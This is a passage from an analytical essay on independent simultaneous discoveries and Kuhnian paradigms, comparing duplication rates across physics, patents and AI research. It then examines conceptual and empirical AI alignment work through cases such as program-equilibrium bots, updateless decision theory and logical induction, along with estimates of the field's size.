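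The two rates are hardly comparable, so this comparison is only weak evidence against the claim that young fields have less duplication. Borrowing a term from another field takes much less work than determining the structure of a protein. Two authors might also write about a newly named virus in the same year because it was in the news, without having the same idea about it. Clancy thinks 5.6% is too high, because the count includes cases in which one author used a new term in two papers, and considers 2 to 3% plausible. Evolutionary medicine also has a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, since its members all accept the theory of natural selection and use it to choose their problems.

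The measured rate of duplication is much lower for patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever had made the invention first, and its patent office held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. The office decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%. Inventors and their lawyers may have settled or avoided many other disputes, so this count too depends on which disputes people chose to pursue.

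| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Share of discoveries that are multiples, if Niehans's model fits Merton and Barber's catalogue | 33% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine that appeared in two or more papers in their first year | 5.6% |
| Proteins with more than one independent discoverer | 2.9% |
| Scientists in 1966 whose current project somebody had already anticipated | 1.2% |
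| Patent applications that led to a dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

The highest rate is more than a thousand times the lowest. Most of this range must come from the methods, because the catalogues select famous discoveries and the patent office counted only formal disputes. Comparing figures produced in such different ways cannot show whether a paradigm makes a difference.

### A comparison of physics with AI research

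Recent work on citations has made it possible to apply one method to several fields. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, trained a model that gives each paper a position in an abstract space according to the later work that builds on it. Two papers that report the same discovery should lead to the same later work and so lie close together. Among 332,518 papers from American physics journals, the method found 18,417 especially close pairs published in the same year.

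Of the 80 papers with more than 300 citations, all checked by hand, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, 30 were cases in which the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, and 16 were neither. Fewer than half of even the most prominent candidates were therefore multiples, and the share among the thousands of less cited pairs is unknown.

The work also revealed a weakness in Li and colleagues' index of displacement, which falls when later authors cite a paper together with works it references. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and independently François Englert and Robert Brout, explained why some particles have mass. Higgs cited the rival paper, and later physicists cited both, so the index counts the rival paper as a predecessor that Higgs's paper did not displace. That one citation lowered his score from 0.28 to −0.27, while Englert and Brout's paper scored 0.15. Li and colleagues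 kept only papers above 0.2, so by these figures they would have missed both papers in a famous multiple. A field whose members carefully cite rivals could appear to have fewer multiples for that reason alone.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) adapted Kim and colleagues' method to papers from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. It concluded that simultaneous discoveries were about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. This is one of the few direct comparisons of two fields, and because AI research is the younger field, the result seems to favour the claim that fields without a shared paradigm produce less duplicated research.

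This evidence is weak, however, because the number of multiples depends heavily on the filters. The search began with 483,809 pairs of similar papers from the same year that had no author in common. Filters for citations and subject reduced these to 162, of which only four were on the same topic. A separate check of the original pairs classified 0.2% of them as genuine multiples, which would be nearly a thousand pairs.

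That check also required that neither paper cite the other. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had confirmed their cases by finding a passage or reference in which the authors acknowledged the rival work. Under the no-citation rule, Higgs's paper and its rival would not count as a pair. Neither method finds a duplicate that a competing team published elsewhere, which may be common in AI, where researchers can choose among several large conferences.

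*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* attributes the difference to preprints, papers that researchers post online before publication. A team that is about to finish can read a rival's preprint, cite it and present its own work as a further step, so two parallel discoveries look like a sequence. If this is right, AI researchers may start duplicate projects as often as physicists do, and the low rate reflects fast communication, regardless of how far they share standards.

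### Measuring agreement

Testing the effect of a paradigm also requires a measure of how much the members of a field agree, and sociologists have tried several. In 1972 Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon asked university scientists to rank fields by their degree of agreement on theory and method. The scientists ranked physics and chemistry above sociology and political science, which matches Kuhn's account but may partly reflect the reputation of physics.

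Stephen Cole objected in 1983 that such rankings describe the settled core of a field, the material in its textbooks. At the research frontier, where scientists evaluate new work, he found about as much disagreement in the natural sciences as in the social sciences. This is a serious problem for the claim about multiples, because people make discoveries at the frontier. Physicists who agree on mechanics but not on what to try next won't necessarily work on the same problems.

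More recent measures use published papers. Daniele Fanelli compared how often papers in different disciplines reported support for the hypothesis they tested, reasoning that researchers in fields with less agreement have more freedom to find what they expect. He found the lowest share in space science and the highest in psychology and psychiatry. This share is at best an indirect sign of agreement, since researchers could also report many positive results because they test safe hypotheses.

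Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk built a dictionary of words that express agreement for *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge* (2022). Three readers each read 50 to 70 abstracts and marked the words that authors used when their results agreed with work they cited. A language model suggested similar words, and the readers compared words in pairs to decide which expressed agreement more strongly. All these abstracts came from physics journals, because the database of social science papers did not mark citations within the text. In physics, "agreement" often means that a calculation matches a measurement. Sociologists may express agreement with colleagues differently, so a count of these words could make sociology look more divided than it is.

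Nobody seems to have compared any of these measures with rates of multiples. The measures might not suit that comparison anyway, because they mostly record whether scientists accept each other's findings, while the claim depends on whether scientists choose the same questions. Researchers who accept all the same results can work on different problems, and rivals who think each other's theories absurd may be trying to explain the same experiment.

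A more direct method would be to ask members of a field to name the ten open questions they consider most important and compare how much their lists overlap. The answers would also show how many people are interested in each question, which is the input required for the crowding model.

### Evidence on communication, and a test of paradigms

Structural biology therefore provides a fairly clean test of crowding within a single paradigm. There is also some evidence on communication. In 2000, the American patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Clancy cites a study in which Lück and colleagues found that the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15% after the change. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work they could not have known about, but secrecy was not the main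 cause of the overlap, since most of it remained.

The closest thing to a natural experiment on shared problems is the First World War, which cut German and Austrian scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. Journals from the other side arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. In a study Clancy describes, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers before and during the war. Until 1914, an American paper resembled the closest papers from Germany and its allies about as much as the closest American ones. The resemblance to the German side's papers then declined every year until the war ended.

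Scientists who stopped reading each other's work thus drifted towards different subjects instead of duplicating each other's research. This happened even though they had all been trained in the same paradigms, and it supports the idea that a common literature keeps people on the same problems. The evidence is only suggestive, because papers with similar titles do not necessarily report the same discovery, and governments at war may have directed their scientists to different tasks. The two sides also took years to drift apart, so they may have duplicated each other's work more than usual early in the war.

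Better communication and shared methods can also have opposite effects on duplication. Niehans expected multiples in economics to become rarer as economists published in English and received more uniform training in mathematics, because they would find it easier to read each other's work. He also expected the enormous growth in publications to counteract this decline. If shared methods cause duplication, however, more uniform training should make multiples more common. To separate the two effects, a count of multiples in economics by decade would also need to record whether each discoverer could have read the others' work.

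None of these studies includes a field without a paradigm. Physics, mathematics, structural biology and even evolutionary medicine all have at least one theory or method that nearly everyone accepts, so their rates of duplication cannot show what happens without one. There are almost no such rates for the social sciences, where Merton expected the comparison to be informative.

Disciplines may also be the wrong units for this test, because a paradigm can belong to a small specialty. In sociology, members of some specialties share methods, while members of others share very little. Hagstrom analysed competition in 35 specialties as well as among individual scientists. A new survey could do the same for the social sciences, using his question about current projects together with the lists of open questions. Comparing specialties with equally crowded questions but different levels of agreement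 on methods would then show whether a paradigm has any effect beyond that of crowding.

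## Conceptual alignment work: shared standards and independent rediscovery

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people want. *Conceptual alignment work* defines, analyses or proves things about the goals and behaviour of these systems, mainly without experiments on them. Many of the researchers call the field pre-paradigmatic, which makes it a better test of the claim about duplication than physics or structural biology. But it is harder to study, because much of the work appears on LessWrong, an online forum, and nobody seems to have counted the independent rediscoveries in it. The available evidence is researchers' opinions about their field and a handful of cases.

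### How alignment researchers describe their field

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, compares his field with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation different problems require. Readers of a complexity theory paper hardly need to know who wrote it, because it usually offers one of a few types of result they have been trained to interpret, such as a faster algorithm or a proof that no algorithm can be faster than a certain limit. Readers of a new alignment post guess which school it belongs to from the author's name and some keywords.

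This resembles Kuhn's description of schools and suggests duplicates will be hard to notice. Anyone in complexity theory can compare two algorithms for the same problem, but if two alignment schools publish the same idea in different words, a reader who sorts posts by author has little reason to compare them.

Shimi would prefer several paradigms for each part of alignment to a single paradigm for the whole field. He describes the field's task as making AIs well-behaved, and points out that researchers have not settled which AIs they mean or what good behaviour is. If they all studied one fundamental concept, such as agency, they might need decades to understand it. They would also probably choose the wrong definition of the problem if they all accepted one now.

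Shimi therefore started Refine, a three-month programme for people with new approaches, at the AI safety company Conjecture. One reason, according to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), was that the feedback and mentorship available to newcomers focused on a few existing research directions. This counts against the idea that people spread out when they have no paradigm, since newcomers evidently went where they could find teachers. Refine took five people and ran once. Conjecture's *What I learned running Refine* explains that meeting the programme's original aim would have taken more effort, and that a larger training programme was already doing well at expanding conceptual research.

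Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment, sees much more variety. He argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, newcomers who can lead research go in a new direction. He gives the examples of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Shimi, and thinks none of them speeds up the others much. Assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might double the speed of one programme. Soares tried several ways of getting people who can lead research to do so in the same direction, but failed. He thinks this is because there are very many possible approaches, and the few people with any intuition about where to look have different intuitions.

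Soares illustrates the problem with a model in which every programme would succeed after exactly 30 years, so starting more programmes would not make the first success come sooner. One reader replied that research is less predictable. If each programme has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average, ten independent programmes will produce their first success after an average of three years, as fast as if the ten had worked together perfectly.

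The reply implies that a researcher can be replaceable even if nobody else would produce the same results. If one of the ten researchers leaves, the average wait for a solution rises only from three years to three years and four months, because the others' approaches could also solve the problem. The loss would be far greater if only one of the ten approaches could work and the person who left was the only one pursuing it. So even if Soares is right that alignment researchers don't overlap, the value of each one depends on how many of their approaches would work, which nobody knows.

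Researchers who do not build on each other's work can also repeat it. Another reader thought this was happening in alignment, and partly blamed the culture of LessWrong. The reader said that people there prefer to reinvent ideas in their own terms because it is more fun and earns more approval, whereas academic journals force authors to build on earlier work. The reader thought alignment researchers could have understood agency several years sooner by starting from the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes agents as systems that predict their surroundings.

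### Whether "pre-paradigmatic" is the right label

Wentworth's guide for newcomers, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, quotes Kuhn's passage about writers on optics before Newton, who each rebuilt the subject from its foundations, and adds that this "very much applies to alignment research". Wentworth concludes that researchers must put a lot of effort into explaining their concepts, tools and strategy to people who do not share them, and that these discussions will eventually help create a paradigm.

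Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, an approach becomes a paradigm because it solves problems that people in rival schools already consider urgent. Kwa therefore advises researchers to find out which problems leaders of very different groups consider important, and then solve them with their own methods. Impressive results would persuade the other groups in a way that explanations would not.

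Kwa is closer to the text. Electricians accepted Franklin's theory because it explained the effects they all wanted to understand. But his advice would also tend to increase duplication. Suppose that five schools each have a list of 40 open questions, that ten questions are on every list, and that the rest appear on only one. If 20 researchers choose at random among all 160 questions, the crowding model predicts that more than one person will work on 6% of the questions attempted. If they choose only among the ten that everyone considers important, the figure is 69%. (They might still get different results, since Kwa wants them to keep their own methods.)

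Others object to the label itself. One critic points out that Kuhn's theory has little clear empirical support beyond his own case studies, and that he wrote mainly about fields like physics, whose members want to understand nature and can disagree about what counts as an explanation. Alignment researchers want to build a particular thing, a very powerful AI that is good for humanity. They largely agree on that goal but are confused about how to reach it, so the critic considers the Apollo programme a better comparison.

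*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note on agent foundations (the mathematical study of agents and their goals), accepts the label but makes a similar distinction. Researchers in this area have no agreed concepts, theories or methods, but they generally agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm. If this is correct, the first premise of the argument from Kuhn fails for agent foundations. Researchers may be working on the same few questions, such as what an agent is, and giving answers in terms too different to compare.

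Other descriptions of the field fit Kuhn's account better. According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, alignment researchers work in such varied ways that no single description fits what the work is like. These accounts are compatible if researchers agree on problems as broad as "what is an agent?" but divide them into different smaller questions. Duplication would then depend on how much the smaller questions overlap, and nobody has compared researchers' lists of them.

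### The step from no paradigm to irreplaceable work

Soares comes closest to arguing that alignment work is hard to replace because the field has no paradigm, though none of these people quite says so. He compares the leaders of alignment research to Napoleon, who never found other generals with his talent, and to Bismarck, whom he calls irreplaceable. But he concludes that the field will advance slowly, and does not ask whether two researchers ever make the same discovery.

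Wentworth has made the two parts of the argument separately. In his guide, he presents the lack of a paradigm as a reason to work independently, and in his later question, *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, he recommends learning from singletons. He does not say in the question that singletons are more common in young fields. In the guide, he even warns against assuming this, quoting Shimi's remark that most people who try to do something new end up in "the most obvious direction which everyone else has tried".

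Wentworth thinks newcomers rediscover ideas because they have similar backgrounds. Most can program, know some machine learning and read the same blog, so an idea that draws only on this background may well already exist. He recommends bringing in knowledge that other alignment researchers lack, and has himself drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

In one reply to Soares, for example, a self-described newcomer suggested giving several AIs different goals, so that a plan would go ahead only if it satisfied all of them, and added that somebody must already have thought of using an adversarial process this way. Another reply listed questions that would occur to almost anyone who had just heard that AI might be dangerous: whether people could read a model's internals, whether they could stop it from becoming an agent, and whether some easy trick would avoid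 the problem. Early researchers each had to investigate these questions themselves, but later ones can read the answers.

Like the economists who rediscovered diminishing utility, these people were repeating the results that were easiest to find. The best evidence about duplication of difficult results comes from individual cases.

### Programs that read each other's code

The clearest example of duplicated work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way end up with 1 point each.

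Now suppose each player submits a computer program to play the game, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 3 points each. If one player switches to anything else, the other player's program will defect, and the player who switched will get at most 1 point. Neither player has a reason to switch, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

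*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits this result to Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988), and says that Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) showed it again. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), all four describe the same program, so there is no dispute over whether they found the same thing, as there is with the pioneers of energy conservation.

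It is less certain whether the four worked independently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, write that Tennenholtz "reproduced" the result in research on systems with many agents. Neither they nor Oesterheld report whether Tennenholtz or Rubinstein knew of the earlier work. They could easily have missed it. Oesterheld lists no journal for McAfee's paper, only a page on McAfee's website. Howard published in *Theory and Decision*, Rubinstein gave the result a section in a book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz published in *Games and Economic Behavior*.

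If all three later discoveries were independent, people were finding the result about once every seven years after 1984. At that rate, the chance that 20 years would pass without anybody finding it is 5%. If just one of the three was independent, the chance is 37%. Either way, McAfee's result looks fairly replaceable. But this result attracts attention because several people found it, so a typical result is likely to be much less replaceable.

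The last version, Tennenholtz's, had the most influence. He introduced the term *program equilibrium*, and Barasz and colleagues list several lines of work that followed, including theorems about which outcomes such programs can sustain and a search for programs that groups of defectors cannot exploit. Their paper also named Howard and McAfee, but two years later *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) still described Tennenholtz as the first to study the game. This fits Merton's point that a repeated discovery is more likely to be noticed.

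None of the four was doing alignment research. They worked in or close to game theory, where researchers share a definition of a game, a standard for solving one, and the Prisoner's Dilemma as a favourite puzzle. This duplicate comes from a field with something like a paradigm, and it seems to have lasted because the results appeared in places with few readers in common.

### What alignment researchers added

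The simple program fails if one player adds a harmless comment to the code, because the two programs are then no longer identical and both defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it will do, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes.

Vladimir Slepnev found a solution in an unpublished draft, which Barasz and colleagues developed into their paper. Their *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

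Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why two FairBots cooperate with each other. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This reasoning can be formalized in the system, so the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" and, by Löb's theorem, P itself. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their programmers used different languages. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

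FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could gain a point by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

Neither Oesterheld nor *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* mentions an independent discovery of FairBot. On this evidence FairBot is a singleton, but other people were working on the same problem. Barasz and colleagues describe an attempt by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for pairs of strategies that remain consistent when each responds to the other's output. Some games had several such pairs and others had none, so the method did not produce a usable program.

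Oesterheld solved the problem differently in 2019, with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Two such programs do not run forever, because at each step one of them may cooperate without running the other. If ε is 5%, the chain stops after 20 steps on average, and it always ends in cooperation. An opponent that always defects gets 4 points in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15, much less than the 3 points it could get by cooperating.

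| Program | Source | When it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | McAfee, 1984; Howard, 1988; Rubinstein, 1998; Tennenholtz, 2004 | If the opponent's code is the same as its own |
| FairBot | Slepnev, unpublished; Barasz and colleagues, 2014 | If it can prove that the opponent will cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Barasz and colleagues, 2014 | If it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects |
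| ε-grounded FairBot | Oesterheld, 2019 | With probability ε, and otherwise if the opponent does |
| A variant of FairBot | Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022 | If it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's |

In 2022 Oesterheld proved that the last four programs all cooperate with each other if PrudentBot accepts slightly weaker evidence that its opponent would defect. Anyone who only wanted two differently written programs to cooperate could therefore use any of the four. FairBot is a singleton mathematically, but another solution to the same problem existed five years later.

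Five years is a poor estimate of how long a solution would have taken without FairBot, though. Oesterheld was working in an area that FairBot had helped to establish, and without it he might never have taken up the problem. But somebody else might have worked harder if the problem had still been open. The later researchers also knew of the earlier solutions, so they had a reason to find something different, like Kitcher's chemists who move to a less crowded method.

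The result later spread to researchers who train AI systems to play games together. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the proof that two FairBots cooperate and keeps the program's original name. One would expect this reuse once a result has a well-known paper and a memorable name, but the program that recognises identical copies had neither for its first 20 years.

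Some of the alignment researchers' conclusions overlapped with earlier work. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best possible program of the kind they study, and they note that these resemble earlier results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning about games between programs that can read each other's code. The earlier results concern a different class of programs, so Barasz and colleagues did not repeat a theorem. But the overlap shows that researchers with new concepts can reach conclusions that an older field already has.

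### Decision theory and simulators

Barasz and colleagues drew some inspiration from *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle about rational choice. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million only if the predictor predicted that the person would take that box alone. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, but people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave richer.

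*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that Steven Brams in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979 both saw that Newcomb's problem closely resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent. A player's choice in the dilemma is good evidence of what the opponent will do, just as the choice of boxes is good evidence of what the predictor did. Brams is a political scientist and Lewis was a philosopher, so this looks like another duplicate across disciplines, this time only four years apart. Philosophers already knew both puzzles, and the resemblance is easy to see once the two are compared.

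Alignment researchers and academic philosophers later reached a similar answer to such puzzles. Their idea is that people should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning which situation they were in. In one example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to people who would have paid after tails. Somebody who has seen tails has nothing to gain by paying. As a policy, however, paying is worth $4,950 on average, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100.

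Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a theory of this kind, *updateless decision theory*, on LessWrong in 2009. In 2010 the philosopher Christopher Meacham published *cohesive decision theory*, which tells people to do what they would originally have wanted to commit themselves to. The proposals appeared so close together that neither man is likely to have taken the idea from the other, though both could draw on an older debate about the value of binding oneself in advance. Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 argument for taking only the opaque box is a looser match. He started from causal decision theory, whose supporters usually take both boxes, and changed how it represents the person's own decision.

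Dai and Meacham probably made the same discovery independently, at least in their central recommendation. If so, their case is evidence against the main claim from within conceptual alignment work, because the idea was difficult and they belonged to communities with different standards. But they shared a set of puzzles. In philosophy, a well-known puzzle can partly serve as a paradigm, since it gives people with different methods the same thing to explain.

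A more recent possible case of independent rediscovery involves language models, AI systems that learn to predict text. In September 2022, the pseudonymous LessWrong author janus argued that such a model is best understood as a simulator, which can produce many characters without having the goals of any of them. Three months later, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that language models learn to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written a text. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles.

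Only janus and Andreas plausibly arrived at the same idea independently. Shanahan and colleagues cited janus, so they were building on an existing idea. Janus and Andreas both distinguished the model from the characters in its text, but janus was mainly interested in what kind of thing the model is, and Andreas in what information it represents. Both were also responding to the same new systems, which anyone could use. If this is a duplicate, easy access to those systems explains it at least as well as the state of the field does.

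### Logical induction as a singleton

The best candidate for a singleton in conceptual alignment work is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Somebody might reasonably give a 10% chance that a very distant digit of π is a 7. But ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 100%, even if nobody has had time to find the proof.

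Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a betting market. A bet on a statement with a probability of 10% costs 10 cents and pays a dollar if the statement turns out true. Their criterion is that no reasonably fast betting strategy can win an unlimited amount against these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the prices showed a pattern of mistakes, some strategy could exploit it. They also give a procedure that meets the criterion, though it is far too slow for practical use.

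One respondent to Wentworth's question nominates this result, having at first assumed that it could not be true in any interesting sense. Logicians often show that a procedure is impossible by constructing a statement that refers to it, such as one that is true exactly when the procedure gives it a probability below one half. Logical induction gets around this obstacle. The respondent lists several precursors, including Bruno de Finetti's work on probability and betting, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's on probability and finance, research on combining expert forecasts, and earlier attempts by MIRI researchers and their associates, but judges that nobody else was close before Garrabrant.

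This is an informed opinion, but the precursors could be read as evidence for or against it. Several people in and around MIRI, a small organisation, had already worked on the problem, and other fields had developed much of the mathematics of betting. MIRI would still have wanted a solution if Garrabrant had never joined, but few people elsewhere seem to have been looking for one. Without him, the result might have come a few years later, or several decades later if MIRI's other researchers had been absent too.

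The lack of a second discovery since 2016 is also weak evidence. Unlike Mendel's laws, logical induction was noticed, and the people most likely to rediscover it had read the paper. Even if nobody had read it, the chance of ten years passing without a rediscovery would be 90% if the yearly chance of rediscovery were 1%, and 60% if it were 5%.

Published work is a poor guide to who was close to making a discovery. Robin Hanson has a model of how fast alien civilisations might spread through the universe. According to another reply, whose writer warns that this is from memory, Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had worked on related questions, said he once had all the components of this model but did not think of combining them. Nobody could have learned this from Sandberg's papers. His case also shows that someone can have all the parts of a discovery without being about to make it.

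Apparent rivals can also give a false impression of independent rediscovery. According to a reply about Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, the only people who came close to it, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, arguably did so because of Einstein's own work in progress, and might not have been close without him. The same could be true of a small institute where colleagues discuss unfinished ideas every week.

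Historians of alignment research have one advantage, because many of its researchers post dated, half-finished ideas on a public forum, whereas most scientists keep theirs in notebooks. Somebody could read everything that Garrabrant's predecessors posted before 2016, list the parts of the solution that each had, and ask them what they had planned to try next. This would be much better evidence of whether anyone else was close than one reader's impression, though it would not prove that nobody was.

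Singletons also occur in mature fields, so a few examples from alignment would not support the main claim. Another nominee is singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of how certain statistical models learn. It came from statistics and algebraic geometry, which have well-established standards, and the person who nominated it knew of nobody else developing the same mathematics.

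### Separate communities and small numbers

The duplicates here appeared a few months to 20 years apart, and most were published for different readers. This is more consistent with slow communication between communities than with crowding. In the 1980s, hardly anyone was working on programs that read each other's code, yet two people found the same program within four years of each other.

LessWrong may have more duplicated work than its posts show. When somebody posts an idea there, others working on the same idea may read it within days and stop, or present their own version as a comment. Merton would have called these forestalled multiples. A duplicate in a philosophy journal is published separately because its author did not see the post and had to wait for reviewers. The record will therefore contain mostly duplicates between communities, even if duplicated effort is just as common within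 them.

The field's small size could explain the rest. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post from around 2023, estimates that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide and perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. The field has grown since, but *PSA*, a post by two AI safety researchers, argues that very few people work directly on how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans). Much of what people call alignment research is less directly connected to that problem.

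In the crowding model, such numbers are enough to make duplication rare. If 60 people do conceptual work and choose at random among 300 questions, about 10% of the questions attempted will have more than one person working on them. With 600 people and the same questions, the figure is 69%. We would therefore expect little duplication in conceptual alignment work, as in any field of this size with this many open questions, with or without a paradigm.

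Why alignment work is hard to replace matters to somebody deciding what to work on, because a lack of researchers is easier to change than a lack of shared standards. If the cause is small numbers, the advantage will shrink as more people join, even if they never agree on a paradigm, but if the cause is disagreement, the advantage could survive a large increase in numbers. Soares expects newcomers to keep choosing new directions, while Conjecture's complaint about mentorship suggests that many will join existing ones.

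Comparing alignment with a mature specialty of the same size would help to separate the two explanations. Provability logic, the branch of mathematics that supplied the methods for FairBot, might be suitable because it is small and its researchers agree on what a proof is. If they duplicated each other's work as rarely as alignment researchers do, small size would be enough to explain the low duplication without Kuhn's account of paradigms.

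Somebody would also have to measure duplication in alignment without starting from famous cases. They could draw 100 conceptual posts at random and pay specialists in game theory, philosophy and logic to search for earlier or simultaneous versions of the main idea in each. If the specialists found such versions for ten posts, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, not counting duplicates they missed. The specialists would need to come from outside the field, since most known duplicates were in literature that alignment researchers had little reason to read.

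## Empirical alignment work from 2024 to 2026

Empirical alignment work tests claims about the goals and behaviour of AI systems by training or examining actual models. It grew quickly between 2024 and 2026, and researchers came to rely on many of the same models, tools and tests. If shared problems and methods cause duplication, multiples should be more common in this work than in conceptual work. Some did appear, and in one case two teams published the same method under the same name about a week apart. But by then the field also had more researchers, who published quickly and often cited rival work. Those changes would raise the number of known multiples even if shared methods had no effect.

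### Shared models, tools and lists of problems

Much of this research uses *open-weight* models. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anybody can run the model, retrain it or examine its internal activity. Researchers working independently can therefore experiment on exactly the same model. Popular choices include Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen.

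Sharing is probably most extensive in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a neural network. The field has a benchmark, SAEBench, for one of its main methods, and many researchers publish their code. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a list of about 800 links, includes tools that the AI company Anthropic released for tracing how a model arrives at its output and for auditing its behaviour.

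These researchers also share a list of questions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) listed the problems they thought the field should work on next. They came from Anthropic, its competitor Google DeepMind, and several universities and small research organisations. Like the pooled clues in Nakajima's example with sixteen boxes, such a list could lead several people to the same problem. Arb's review might partly counteract this, because it names people working in many of the areas it covers and sometimes estimates how many there are. But it covers only published work, and somebody choosing a project also needs to know about other people's unpublished work.

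Many newcomers enter through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors. A mentor can act like Kitcher's laboratory director and give two trainees different projects, but can't control what the many people outside the programme work on. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026.

### Where the researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, compared with an estimate of 300 in 2022. It assigns each organisation to one category, and the totals for active organisations are as follows.

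| Main type of work | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations of what models can and will do | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 |
| Everything else | 98 |

The theory row would have been almost twice as large if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not stopped its technical research in 2024. The analysis now lists the institute under advocacy.

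These figures are intuitive guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and the one-category rule puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability. One reader noticed that each new version had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. Counting by organisation also tends to miss people who work alone, as several of the best-known conceptual researchers do. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people at AI companies work on adjusting models' behaviour after initial training, and so work on alignment "in some sense".

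Papers show the same imbalance. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 101 papers on AI safety in 2023 and 744 in 2025, and two of them had already accepted 999 in 2026. When a language model sorted all 2,328 such papers since 2019 by title and abstract, it put 657 under interpretability and 27 under agent foundations. (Conceptual researchers often publish on forums instead, so the true gap is smaller.)

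Growth on this scale can increase duplication even if methods stay the same. Suppose the field had 1,200 open questions throughout, and the number of researchers rose from 300 to 600. In the crowding model, the share of attempted questions that more than one person is working on would rise from 12% to 23%. But new AI models give researchers new questions to study, so crowding may have increased by less.

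### The dispute over a paradigm in interpretability

Researchers often call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic. In *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, Daniel Tan (2024) used a well-known thought experiment about a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. A neuroscientist who disabled its parts one by one and noted what stopped working would not learn how it computes anything. Interpretability researchers do much the same to language models, and Tan suspected that they lacked good enough concepts to understand what they saw.

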